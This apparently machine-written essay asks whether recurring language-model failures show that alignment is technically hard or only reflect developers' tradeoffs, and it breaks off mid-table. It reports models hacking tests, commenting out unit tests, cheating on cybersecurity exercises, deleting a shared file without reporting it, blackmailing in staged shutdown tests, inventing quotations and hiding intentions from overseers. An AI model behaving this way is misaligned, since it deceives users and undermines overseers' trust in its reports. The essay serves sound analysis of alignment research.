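# What Tradeoff Explanations of Recurring AI Failures Imply About How Hard Alignment Is

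## Recurring failures, tradeoffs and what "hard" means

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. For years, users have seen these assistants make things up, flatter people, and cheat on tasks and then report success. Developers reduce a fault in one release and often see it return in a later one, sometimes in a new form.

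Researchers disagree about what these recurring failures imply for alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend. One natural reading is that alignment must be hard, because developers who cannot stop a chatbot from flattering people are unlikely to align a far more capable system. The rival reading is a tradeoff explanation, in which a failure recurs because developers knew how to reduce it but chose to ship the product anyway, since reducing it would have meant giving up something they wanted more. On this account, the recurrence is evidence about developers' priorities and has little bearing on how hard alignment is.

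### How developers train a language model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how strongly each part of its network affects the next. Training means adjusting them. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, contains a great deal of information about the world but has no particular tendency to be helpful. It continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

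Developers turn the base model into an assistant with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Usually a second model then learns to predict their preferences, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a program that checks whether the final answer matches or whether the code passes its tests. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications and they decide the model is good enough to release.

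Training uses a rater's approval as a proxy for a good answer, and a passed test as a proxy for working software. These proxies are usually accurate, but when they aren't, training pushes the model towards getting approval or passing the test.

### Four failures

Fabrication, which most people call hallucination, is when a model states something false as fact instead of saying that it does not know. For example, someone asks when the footbridge in their village opened, and the model answers "1931" even though it has no reliable information about the date.

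A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. For example, a man says he plans to put his savings into an ice-cream shop on a street that already has two, and the model calls it a bold idea with real promise.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a faulty tax calculator pass its tests. The model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected sums. Real cases are similar. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases".

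A model oversells when it presents incomplete or flawed work as finished and sound. For example, a lawyer asks a model to check forty contracts for a missing clause, and it reads twenty-five and reports that all forty are in order. Overselling often accompanies reward hacking, but either can occur alone. A model may do a job badly without cheating and still describe it as complete, or it may rig a test and admit it in its summary.

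These failures are much more common in some models and tasks than in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques can make failures such as fabrication and faulty code less common, but not rare enough for many high-stakes uses.

### A filter that loses letters

A fault can persist for years even when its cause is well understood. A spam filter, for example, scores each incoming message on how closely it resembles junk and sends everything above a threshold to the junk folder. But some real mail resembles junk. A bank's genuine warning about a suspicious payment looks a lot like a forged one. A lower threshold therefore catches more junk but also more real mail, and a higher one lets more of both through. Suppose the mail company has a new filter, which it can run at three thresholds, and an old one that it has not yet replaced. The figures for this example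 are invented.

| Filter | Junk blocked, per 1,000 junk messages | Real mail delivered, per 1,000 real letters |
|---|---|---|
| New, low threshold | 990 | 960 |
| New, middle threshold | 950 | 990 |
| New, high threshold | 800 | 999 |
| Old | 800 | 990 |

The new filter's three settings lie on a tradeoff frontier. A tradeoff frontier is the set of best available combinations of two goods, where getting more of one means giving up some of the other. The two goods here are keeping junk out of the inbox and delivering real mail. The operating point is the combination the company ships, whether or not it lies on the frontier. Suppose the company ships the new filter at the middle threshold. The filter will lose ten real letters in every thousand, and customers will keep complaining about them for years, even though all the company's engineers know how to reduce the losses to one in a thousand.

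If the company is still running the old filter, it is at a dominated point, an operating point inside the frontier, where it could reduce the failure without losing any usefulness. The new filter at the high threshold would block exactly as much junk and lose one letter instead of ten. The company may have been careless or slow, or may not have known that the new filter was better.

The frontier also depends on what people know at the time. No threshold in the table both blocks 990 junk messages and delivers 999 real letters. A company that needs both has to wait for someone to find a better way to tell forged warnings from genuine ones. Such a discovery moves the whole frontier outward, which choosing more carefully among the existing thresholds can't do.

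A language model might resemble the filter. If it admits ignorance more readily, it will fabricate less, but it will also withhold some answers it would have got right. Whether all four failures involve a tradeoff like this, and whether developers are really on the tradeoff frontier when they release models, are empirical questions.

### What "hard" can mean

People who ask how hard alignment is may mean any of three things. Technical difficulty is how much new knowledge people need before they can build an aligned system at all. The alignment tax is the extra money, extra time or lost capability involved in having an aligned system instead of an equally useful unaligned one. Practical difficulty is how unlikely real developers, under real pressures, are to build and ship an aligned system.

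The mail company example shows that technical and practical difficulty can differ widely. Losing only one letter in a thousand requires no research, so that goal has no technical difficulty. For a company now at the middle threshold, the tax is 150 more junk messages let through in every thousand. The practical difficulty could be very high, depending on things unrelated to filter design, such as whether customers complain more about junk than about lost letters, or whether a rival is advertising an emptier inbox.

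In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) draws a related distinction between the "problem profile" and the "competence profile". The problem profile consists of technical facts fixed by nature, such as which kinds of training produce models that deceive their developers, or how much competitiveness a developer gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which our civilisation would avoid losing control of AI. The overall chance of avoiding that outcome is the probability of coping with each possible problem profile, weighted by the probability of facing it and summed over all profiles. The size of the alignment tax is part of the problem profile, while people's willingness to pay it helps determine the competence profile.

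Some of the best-known pessimists base their forecasts as much on what they expect people to do as on how hard the problem is technically. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects the first attempt that matters to be lethal, made with whatever clumsy methods people have by then. He does not claim that any difficulty he lists would defeat human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, says he is pessimistic in large part because almost nobody works on the technical challenges he considers central. He calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. Both men think that a great deal remains to be discovered, but their pessimism comes largely from doubting that anyone will discover it in time.

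Other writers use the word only for the technical problem. Sammy Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort required to make an AI system's behaviour and objectives conform with human values well enough to deal with the risks. He notes that this is narrower than the overall difficulty of reaching a safe outcome. The sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), does not count it as an alignment failure when developers, under commercial pressure, deliberately hand decisions to systems that pursue bad proxies for human values. By that rule, a company that knowingly releases a sycophantic model would seem to add nothing to alignment difficulty, though anyone estimating practical difficulty would count the decision as central evidence.

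So the two sides disagree about recurring failures largely because they are estimating different quantities. Two people could agree on every fact about a sycophantic model, including why its developer shipped it, and still disagree about whether it shows that alignment is hard.

### From the steam engine to Apollo

The usual measure of alignment's technical difficulty comes from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sketched the same idea by describing three kinds of scenario: optimistic ones, where existing techniques are largely sufficient; intermediate ones, where success takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort; and pessimistic ones, where nobody can control a system broadly more capable than its makers. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.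 If so, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence that alignment is easy.

Later in 2023 Olah published a graph that put landmarks along the line. Alignment might be trivial, or as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo programme or P versus NP, or it might be impossible. (P versus NP is the question whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one that a computer can solve quickly. It had resisted mathematicians for half a century when Olah drew the graph.)

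Up to Apollo, the scale of landmarks roughly tracks labour, which a determined government can buy, but past Apollo it tracks the need for new ideas, which money does not reliably produce. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) gives the landmarks in person-years, using loose estimates that came mostly from language models. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about three and a half million. P versus NP, which Olah placed beyond Apollo, had taken only some 3,000 to 6,000. The essay puts the work done on AI safety so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, and guesses that the whole task is harder than the steam engine and probably easier than Apollo.

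Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thought current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained worried, and he used Olah's scale to explain why. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that alignment would belong at the trivial or steam-engine end if it only required training away easily detectable behavioural problems such as reward hacking. He adds that developers could still fail at this, which would be particularly embarrassing. The essay is mostly about technical difficulty, but this point is about practical difficulty.

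But Hubinger still thinks it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. He says that little evidence has come in to rule this out, and he is only somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. His reason is that developers have so far faced only the easy versions of their problems. When a person can read what a model did and see that it cheated, the developer can train against the cheating and check whether the fix worked. This stops working once the model's work is too complex for its overseers to follow, or once the model behaves well only when it expects to be checked. In November 2025 Hubinger judged that people could still understand models' work by reviewing it directly, and that the misaligned models they had caught were easy to catch, partly because the models' written reasoning revealed their bad intentions. He expected later models to hide their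 intentions better.

Leike, writing two months later, was more hopeful about much the same evidence. Earlier models had resorted to blackmail in staged tests when they faced shutdown. A colleague made fairly simple additions to the training data that reduced such misbehaviour to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Even so, Leike described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputed Hubinger's premise, arguing that there is already evidence on the hard parts, since today's systems show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation.

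If reward hacking is a steam-engine problem, as Hubinger suggests, one might expect developers to have solved it by now, but they have not. A tradeoff explanation could explain why, since developers may understand a problem perfectly well and still let it return because preventing it would mean giving up something they want more. In that case, does the failure's return show anything about how much of alignment remains undiscovered? If not, might it still show how much developers would have to give up for alignment, or how likely they are to do so?

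## The argument that recurring failures say little about difficulty

If a customer finds out that her email company could lose fewer of her emails but has decided not to, she learns something about the company but almost nothing about spam filters. The tradeoff explanation applies the same reasoning to language models, and it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The failure recurs because developers chose an operating point that includes it.
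2. They would have chosen much the same operating point whether alignment is easy or hard.
3. An observation that is about equally likely under two hypotheses barely favours either of them.

So the recurrence of a failure is weak evidence that alignment is hard.

The argument works only if "hard" means technically difficult. It would fail for practical difficulty, because that depends largely on the choices developers make under pressure.

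Premise 3 is elementary probability, and nobody in the debate disputes it. Premise 1 is a historical claim that people have to check for each failure. Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, though people tend to leave it out, perhaps because it seems to. A developer might choose a failing point precisely because alignment is hard and every better point requires giving up too much. The argument works only if the developer would have made the same choice whether or not alignment was hard.

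### The exchange about past failures

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier complained that the book drew on the misbehaviour of existing systems without mentioning that developers had found ways to deal with it. Her example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a New York Times journalist's marriage in 2023. She wrote that such overt hostility had since become vanishingly rare.

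*Contra Collier on IABIED* (the letters abbreviate the book's title) is a reply to Collier by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It denies that anyone has solved alignment for present models, and the writer offers to bet on what a survey of alignment researchers would find. Its counterexamples include xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "Mecha Hitler" during a spell of antisemitic posts in July 2025, and models that quietly comment out unit tests, disabling the checks their code was supposed to pass.

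Collier replied in the comments, where one of the book's defenders restated its case as an induction from experience. The defender said AIs had got round people's safeguards many times, in ten or so examples, and asked why developers would get it right next time. Collier took this as a point about human fallibility, but the defender rejected that reading. The defender said past failures could be a reason to expect more either because the people involved were incompetent or because the problem is hard, and was sure it was because the problem is hard, having watched very clever friends work on it for years.

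This leaves out the possibility that competent people could have prevented the failures but had other priorities. The next comment, apparently Collier's own, raised this possibility. The commenter could think of plenty of cases of people dismissing worrying behaviour, but few of people failing to align an existing system because the problem was too technically hard. According to the commenter, developers had fixed some of the notorious failures, such as Sydney and MechaHitler. Others, again including MechaHitler, as well as the intense sycophancy of a version of GPT-4, were predictable results of a developer's conflicting incentives. The rest, including most cases of chatbots feeding users' delusions, could be fixed with a little work using current techniques. The commenter's evidence was that existing models vary a lot in how much they misbehave in these ways.

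The variation between companies' models is the best evidence in the comment. If one company sells a model that rarely feeds delusions, and another sells an equally useful model that often does, then somebody knows how to do better. The second company is at a dominated point, meaning that its model could feed delusions less often without being less useful. But the comment doesn't show that the models are equally useful, and the argument doesn't apply to a failure that every leading model shares.

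Another commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied with a failure closer to that description, reward hacking. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had all done it egregiously in some cases, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had reported the same of models from several developers. The commenter said that the companies knew about the problem before release but could not fix it in time, and that it hurt customers. The harm to customers matters because a company may well profit from flattery, but it is harder to see who profits from software that only appears to work. The commenter's other example was a set of unwanted behaviours in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could only patch one at a time because it did not know exactly what caused them.

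The commenter claimed little for this reply, saying that alignment had not been extremely hard in any of these cases, though it might be extremely hard to avoid every problem of this sort before every release. The phrase "quickly enough" also concedes something to the other side, because a company chooses its release date and can delay it to fix a fault. The answer in the thread made a similar point, treating reward hacking as a problem that companies could solve if they tried but were not prioritising.

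Still, a developer who declines to wait for a fix differs from one who has the fix and leaves it out. The first lacks some knowledge, even if a few more months would have supplied it, so the failure does reflect a technical gap, though possibly a small one. Premise 1 is clearly true only of the second developer. Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from applying the word "chose" to both.

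The commenter who began this part of the exchange thought the record so far gives little technical reason for fear, but expected people to "manage to screw things up anyway" through power-seeking or laziness. On this view, the case for technical difficulty has to rest on a prediction that future systems will need to be far better aligned than any system has needed to be yet, and that this will be very hard to achieve. The commenter did not think this prediction unreasonable, and objected only to deriving it from past failures.

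### How far one failure should move an undecided person

Both sides of that exchange treated failures as evidence without putting numbers on them. The usual tool for doing so is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

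Suppose someone thinks alignment is as likely to be hard as easy, so their odds are 1 to 1. (All the probabilities here are invented.) Sycophancy then returns in a new release. The probability of this was 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is easy, since developers sometimes bungle easy problems too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, and the person's belief that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 75%. It is natural to read a recurring failure as evidence that alignment is hard, and with these numbers that reading is correct.

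Now suppose the developer also has a 0.8 probability of picking an operating point with sycophancy, for reasons unrelated to how hard alignment is. The release will then avoid sycophancy only if the developer doesn't pick such a point and the original technical cause doesn't produce sycophancy.

- If alignment is hard, the probability of a clean release is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the probability of the failure is 0.98.
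- If alignment is easy, the probability of a clean release is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the probability of the failure is 0.86.

The ratio is now 0.98 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.14, and belief in "hard" rises only to 53%. The failure is now very likely on either hypothesis, so observing it gives little evidence about which is true.

The result depends heavily on the 0.8, as one can see by varying it and leaving the other numbers alone.

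| Probability that the developer picks a failing point anyway | Probability of failure if hard | Probability of failure if easy | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "hard" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.09 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.46 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.965 | 1.03 | 51% |

Someone who thinks developers knowingly accept one failure in five should still treat a failure's recurrence as fairly good evidence that alignment is hard. The evidence is negligible only for someone with a good deal of confidence in premise 1, and a few well-documented cases of companies choosing badly do not justify that confidence about every failure.

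The calculation also relies implicitly on premise 2, because it uses 0.8 under both hypotheses. If developers are more likely to accept a failure when alignment is hard, because avoiding it means giving up more, then the two figures should differ and the ratio goes up.

Probability theorists call this pattern explaining away. When either of two unrelated causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present makes the other less probable. For example, a passenger whose train is late may suspect a signal fault. If she then hears that there is deep snow on the line, she has less reason to suspect the signals, even though the snow doesn't affect them. Explaining away is part of the theory of Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic diagrams of causes and effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop that theory in the 1980s.

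In the sycophancy example, someone who has seen the failure but doesn't know its cause has a 53% belief that alignment is hard. Suppose this person then reads an internal memo. If it shows that the developer decided to accept the failure, then the failure would have happened whether alignment is hard or easy, so the ratio is exactly 1 and belief in "hard" goes back to 50%. If it shows that the developer made no such decision, the ratio is 3 again and belief goes up to 75%. The memo could change this person's belief much more than the failure did, so finding out why one failure happened is more informative than hearing that another has occurred.

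### Ten failures with one cause

People who find the record discouraging usually have more than one failure in mind, and small ratios can add up. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.14, multiply to a combined ratio of about 3.7. That would move an undecided person to 79%, slightly further than the single failure did before the developer's choice was taken into account.

The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent once the difficulty of alignment is fixed, so that knowing about one failure doesn't help predict the next. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, their readers have only one report. Similarly, ten releases from a company that has decided to ship fast and tolerate some flattery count as roughly one observation.

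If either all ten failures occur or none do, they amount to a single observation, and the ratio stays at 1.14. That assumption may be too strict, since each new release gives the technical cause another chance to produce a failure even if the company's policy never changes. In that case, the policy produces all ten failures with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the technical cause has to produce every one by itself. If alignment is hard, the probability of ten failures is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.87. If alignment is easy, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3¹⁰, or barely above 0.80, so the ratio is about 1.09.

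So ten failures are slightly weaker evidence of difficulty than one. The ratio peaks just below 1.18 after two failures, then declines because a long unbroken run of accidents is very improbable if the problem is easy and fairly improbable even if it is hard. The longer the run, the more it suggests a standing policy, which was equally likely under both hypotheses.

Failures at several companies may not avoid the difficulty, even though the companies have different management. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) blames a series of failures on OpenAI's own decisions. According to the essay, the company was pursuing user engagement with GPT-4o, adopted a naive strategy for reducing reward hacking with o3, and was pushing for raw technical capability in a more recent incident. The author had also predicted that Anthropic's Claude was better in this respect. That prediction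 failed, and the author later added a note telling readers to discount the rest of the post because it came from the same frame of mind. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay thought reinforcement learning itself "just really distorts the cognition of the model", including Claude's.

If Claude has the problem too, OpenAI's short-sightedness cannot be the whole explanation. But the companies still compete for many of the same customers and train their models in similar ways. If competition is the shared cause, the tradeoff argument still holds, because the companies would have accepted the failure even if alignment were easy. If the shared cause is a distortion from reinforcement learning that nobody yet knows how to correct, then premise 1 is false for this failure, the 0.8 should fall towards zero, and the ratio should rise back towards 3. Counting the affected companies cannot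 distinguish these cases, because we would expect to see the failure at all of them either way.

### Weak evidence for "hard" is not evidence for "easy"

A ratio of 1.14 is still greater than 1, so the failures are slight evidence that alignment is hard and no evidence that it is easy. Someone who began at 50% should move to 53%, someone at 80% to 82%, and someone at 10% to 11%. The argument removes most or all of one reason for pessimism, but people who were pessimistic for other reasons can remain so.

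In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger grants that developers have already encountered the inner alignment problem, in which a model acquires goals other than the ones its training was supposed to give it. But he does not think they have "yet encountered the reasons to think that inner alignment would be hard". A good explanation of why today's chatbots flatter people would therefore leave his worry about inner alignment unchanged.

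An argument that alignment is easy needs observations that are more likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard, such as a recurring failure going away. In the running example, a clean release has a probability of 0.02 if alignment is hard and 0.14 if it is easy, so a single clean release would lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to about 13%. This assumes that the failure has really gone and that the model has not merely become better at concealing it. Clean releases are rare in the example, however, and the much more common failures barely change the probability.

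Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues from observations of this sort in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He had expected reinforcement learning to produce far more reward hacking than it has, and he writes that "every release seems to mitigate it". More generally, he thinks models get better at following their developers' intentions as they become more capable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. If he is right about the trend, it is much better evidence that alignment is easy than any explanation of why failures recur. But the trend is open to dispute. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described overselling and cheating as still common on difficult tasks.

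Several commenters on Garriga-Alonso's essay said the models he described did not match their experience. One wrote, "My models lie to me every day," and said they made up quotations, pretended that search results supported their claims and commented out tests. The same commenter had asked ChatGPT to extract quotations from a large PDF, found that essentially all of them were invented, and got more invented ones after insisting on real ones. Others saw this as an ordinary reliability problem and objected to the word "lie". The commenter replied that random mistakes would be fine, but these quotations were just the sort that would have received a high reward if real, and the model had not mentioned that it couldn't read the file properly.

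The argument about difficulty depends on whether anyone could have reduced this behaviour and chose not to. One participant in the thread, who evidently worked on the models at OpenAI, offered to pass the PDF problem on to colleagues. But they described getting models to be completely honest about what they had and had not done as a longer-term effort, and agreed that "band aids or patches" would not achieve it. This testimony counts against premise 1, at least for this failure. A company that could get complete honesty by giving up some usefulness would not need a long research effort to do so, although it might need one to get honesty without losing more usefulness than it was willing to accept.

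Another commenter looked at the same year of evidence as Garriga-Alonso and drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment was at least as hard as it had seemed twelve months earlier. Many things had surprised developers, including reward hacking by coding models and test results spoiled by models' awareness that they were being tested. The commenter thought that all the existing tools reduced the problem a bit but none worked very well.

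A developer's surprise at a failure counts against premise 1, since nobody can choose to accept a failure they did not foresee, but it counts less with each release. By the third or fourth time the failure appears, the developer has had the chance to decide what to do about it, and the tradeoff explanation is about those later appearances.

Even some optimists don't use the tradeoff argument. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) is comparatively hopeful about alignment, but says that someone with that view should be "confused and taken aback" when AIs persistently prove difficult to align. In the terms of the example, this puts the probability of such failures on an easy problem well below 0.86. The essay is about models that frequently cheat on their tasks and sometimes break into people's computers. It is much easier to believe that a company would knowingly accept some flattery in exchange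 for popularity than that it would knowingly accept break-ins in exchange for anything, so puzzlement seems the more honest response to failures like these.

### Where the argument is open to attack

The arithmetic is sound, so objectors have to dispute the premises. Premise 1, that developers chose the failure, is false wherever they were trying to remove it and did not know how. This may be the case for cheating but not for sycophancy, so the premise needs separate evidence for each.

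Premise 2 claims that developers would have chosen the same point on the tradeoff even if alignment were easy. One objection is that avoiding a failure may require giving up a lot because nobody has found a better method. In that case, developers accept the failure partly because alignment is hard.

The objection from commercial pressure is compatible with all three premises. It even depends on premise 2, because its claim is that companies will pick bad operating points however easy the technical problem is. The objection is to how people use the conclusion. Failures that are weak evidence of technical difficulty may be strong evidence of practical difficulty, and both affect whether things will go well.

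Deception again raises a problem for premise 1, because developers can only weigh a failure they can see. If a model successfully hides its aims, nobody has chosen to accept the deception in return for usefulness. If developers see signs of deception and ship the model anyway, premise 1 holds for a failure far more dangerous than flattery.

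## How to tell a chosen tradeoff from an unsolved problem

Premise 1 of the argument is that developers chose an operating point that includes the failure. Outsiders rarely see that choice, only that a new model still fabricates or cheats. A developer can end up shipping such a model in three different ways.

### Three situations that look alike from outside

The developer may have chosen a point on the tradeoff frontier, turning down an available setting with fewer failures to keep more of something else. In that case, reducing the failure requires no new discovery, so the technical difficulty is low. The alignment tax is whatever the developer would have given up, and the practical difficulty depends on the size of that loss and how willing developers are to accept it.

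A developer may also be at a dominated point, like the mail company still running its old filter. Technical difficulty is again low and the tax is zero, so the only obstacles are practical ones such as haste, neglect or a rival's trade secrets. Strictly speaking, premise 1 is false if the developer had never heard of the better method, since nobody can turn down an option they don't know about. The argument's conclusion still holds, though, because somebody knew how to do better, which makes the failure only weak evidence that alignment needs new knowledge.

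The last possibility is that no point on the tradeoff frontier is acceptable. Every known way of making the failure rare enough ruins the product, so the developer either waits or ships the least bad version. Solving the problem requires a new discovery, so the technical difficulty is high. The practical difficulty is probably high too, because a company may sell a model even if it couldn't make it good.

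A chosen point is easy to confuse with a frontier that has no acceptable point, because in both cases the developer is on the frontier and has turned down safer settings. Which one it is depends on what error rate is acceptable, and that varies with the use. A model that gets one date in fifty wrong may be a reasonable tradeoff for a pub quiz but an unsolved problem for a hospital. People who want to argue about which it is have to set the acceptable rate first, or "acceptable" will gradually come to mean whatever the developer shipped.

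Four questions help to separate the three situations:

1. Does a known adjustment reduce the failure, and at what cost?
2. Do equally useful models from other developers fail much less?
3. Does the price of avoiding the failure fall as models improve?
4. Does the fix carry over to situations that developers did not tune it on?

### Telling the models not to cheat

The simplest adjustment is to tell a model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this on 22 leading models with 23 cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each exercise under three prompts, and Kouremetis audited each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours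 and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under it, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

A few sentences of instruction removed about three-quarters of the cheating, and that required no new knowledge. The remainder looks less like a choice. Eight models still got some passes by cheating under the strictest prompt, and in four models the instruction increased the cheating. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A single failure can evidently be partly a dominated point and partly an unsolved problem.

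The instruction involves a real tradeoff only if it reduces the number of exercises the models solve honestly. A lower pass rate doesn't by itself show such a loss. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. If all the cheating stopped and the models solved exactly as many exercises as before, the pass rate would still drop by about fifteen points. The loss is easier to define for fabrication, where it consists of the correct answers that a more cautious model withholds.

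If an adjustment works, a better setting exists, though the developer may not have known about it at release. A failed adjustment is only weak evidence that no better setting exists, because outsiders can usually change only the prompt, while the developer can change the training.

### Comparing developers

As with the chatbots that feed users' delusions, a large gap in cheating between equally useful models would put the worse one at a dominated point. The best public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file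 that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
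| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal reports large margins of error. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the exact order near the top means little. But that uncertainty is too small to explain a 62-point gap, and the spread is strong evidence that developers know how to change the rate of cheating substantially.

Of the Google models compared, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon had the lowest, at 8.0%. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) announced Flash on 2 September, and Gray Swan's report on Neon is dated 18 November, eleven weeks later. The lower rate so soon afterward does not prove that Google could have shipped an honest Flash model in September but did not make the effort.

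That may be right, but the figures fit at least two other explanations. Neon might be worse on something Flash customers pay for, such as speed or low price, in which case both models could lie on the same frontier. Or Google might have learned something between the two releases that moved the frontier, and the September model may have been the best anyone at Google could build at the time. Telling these explanations apart would require models with the same honest task success, price and speed, preferably from the same month. Without such models, the spread shows that the rate can change, but not where the frontier is.

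A more capable model may also cheat less simply because it can do the task. Its cheating rate might then be low on ordinary tasks but rise again on harder ones, with no change in its honesty.

The rate also depends on the software the model runs in. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, had coding agents work on small software projects while a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran inside Google's command-line program, and in all six when it ran inside another program, OpenCode. Six replies per program is a very small sample, but a fair comparison between developers still has to hold the surrounding software fixed as well as usefulness.

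When no developer does much better than the others, the failure their models share may indicate a fundamental limitation of the technology. Reiter (2026) makes this point in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, as an exception to his general view that ranking models has little value. But competition could produce the same pattern, and a shared failure may also be one that none of the developers has looked for.

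### Whether the price falls

A tradeoff can be measured by how much usefulness a developer gives up to reduce a failure by a given amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that last year a developer could halve a model's fabrications only by having it withhold ten correct answers in every hundred, and that this year's model needs to withhold only two. The loss has fallen by four-fifths. If it keeps falling like this with each generation, ordinary progress is easing the tradeoff and the failure probably needs no special breakthrough. If the loss stays the same for years while people work on reducing it, the failure starts to look like an unsolved problem.

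A lower failure rate doesn't show that avoiding the failure now takes a smaller sacrifice of usefulness, though people often treat it as if it did. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Perhaps honesty required less of a sacrifice in Opus 5.5, or perhaps Anthropic accepted a larger one. Measuring the sacrifice takes a comparison in which both the failure and the usefulness vary, for example across models of different sizes. Most studies report failure rates.

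*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) is the widest survey of failure rates. It retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, recent models rarely invented citations, though some still did.

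A fitted trend line for each finding shows how the effect changed with model release date and how much of it remained by September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. A finding counts as expired if the trend has fallen to 0.2 or less by that date. Because this depends on the trend across models, a finding can expire while the effect is still strong in some individual models.

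| Verdict | Findings | Share | What they include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, losing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Inventing names of software packages, fabricating in niche subjects, giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
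| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, random numbers that are not evenly spread |

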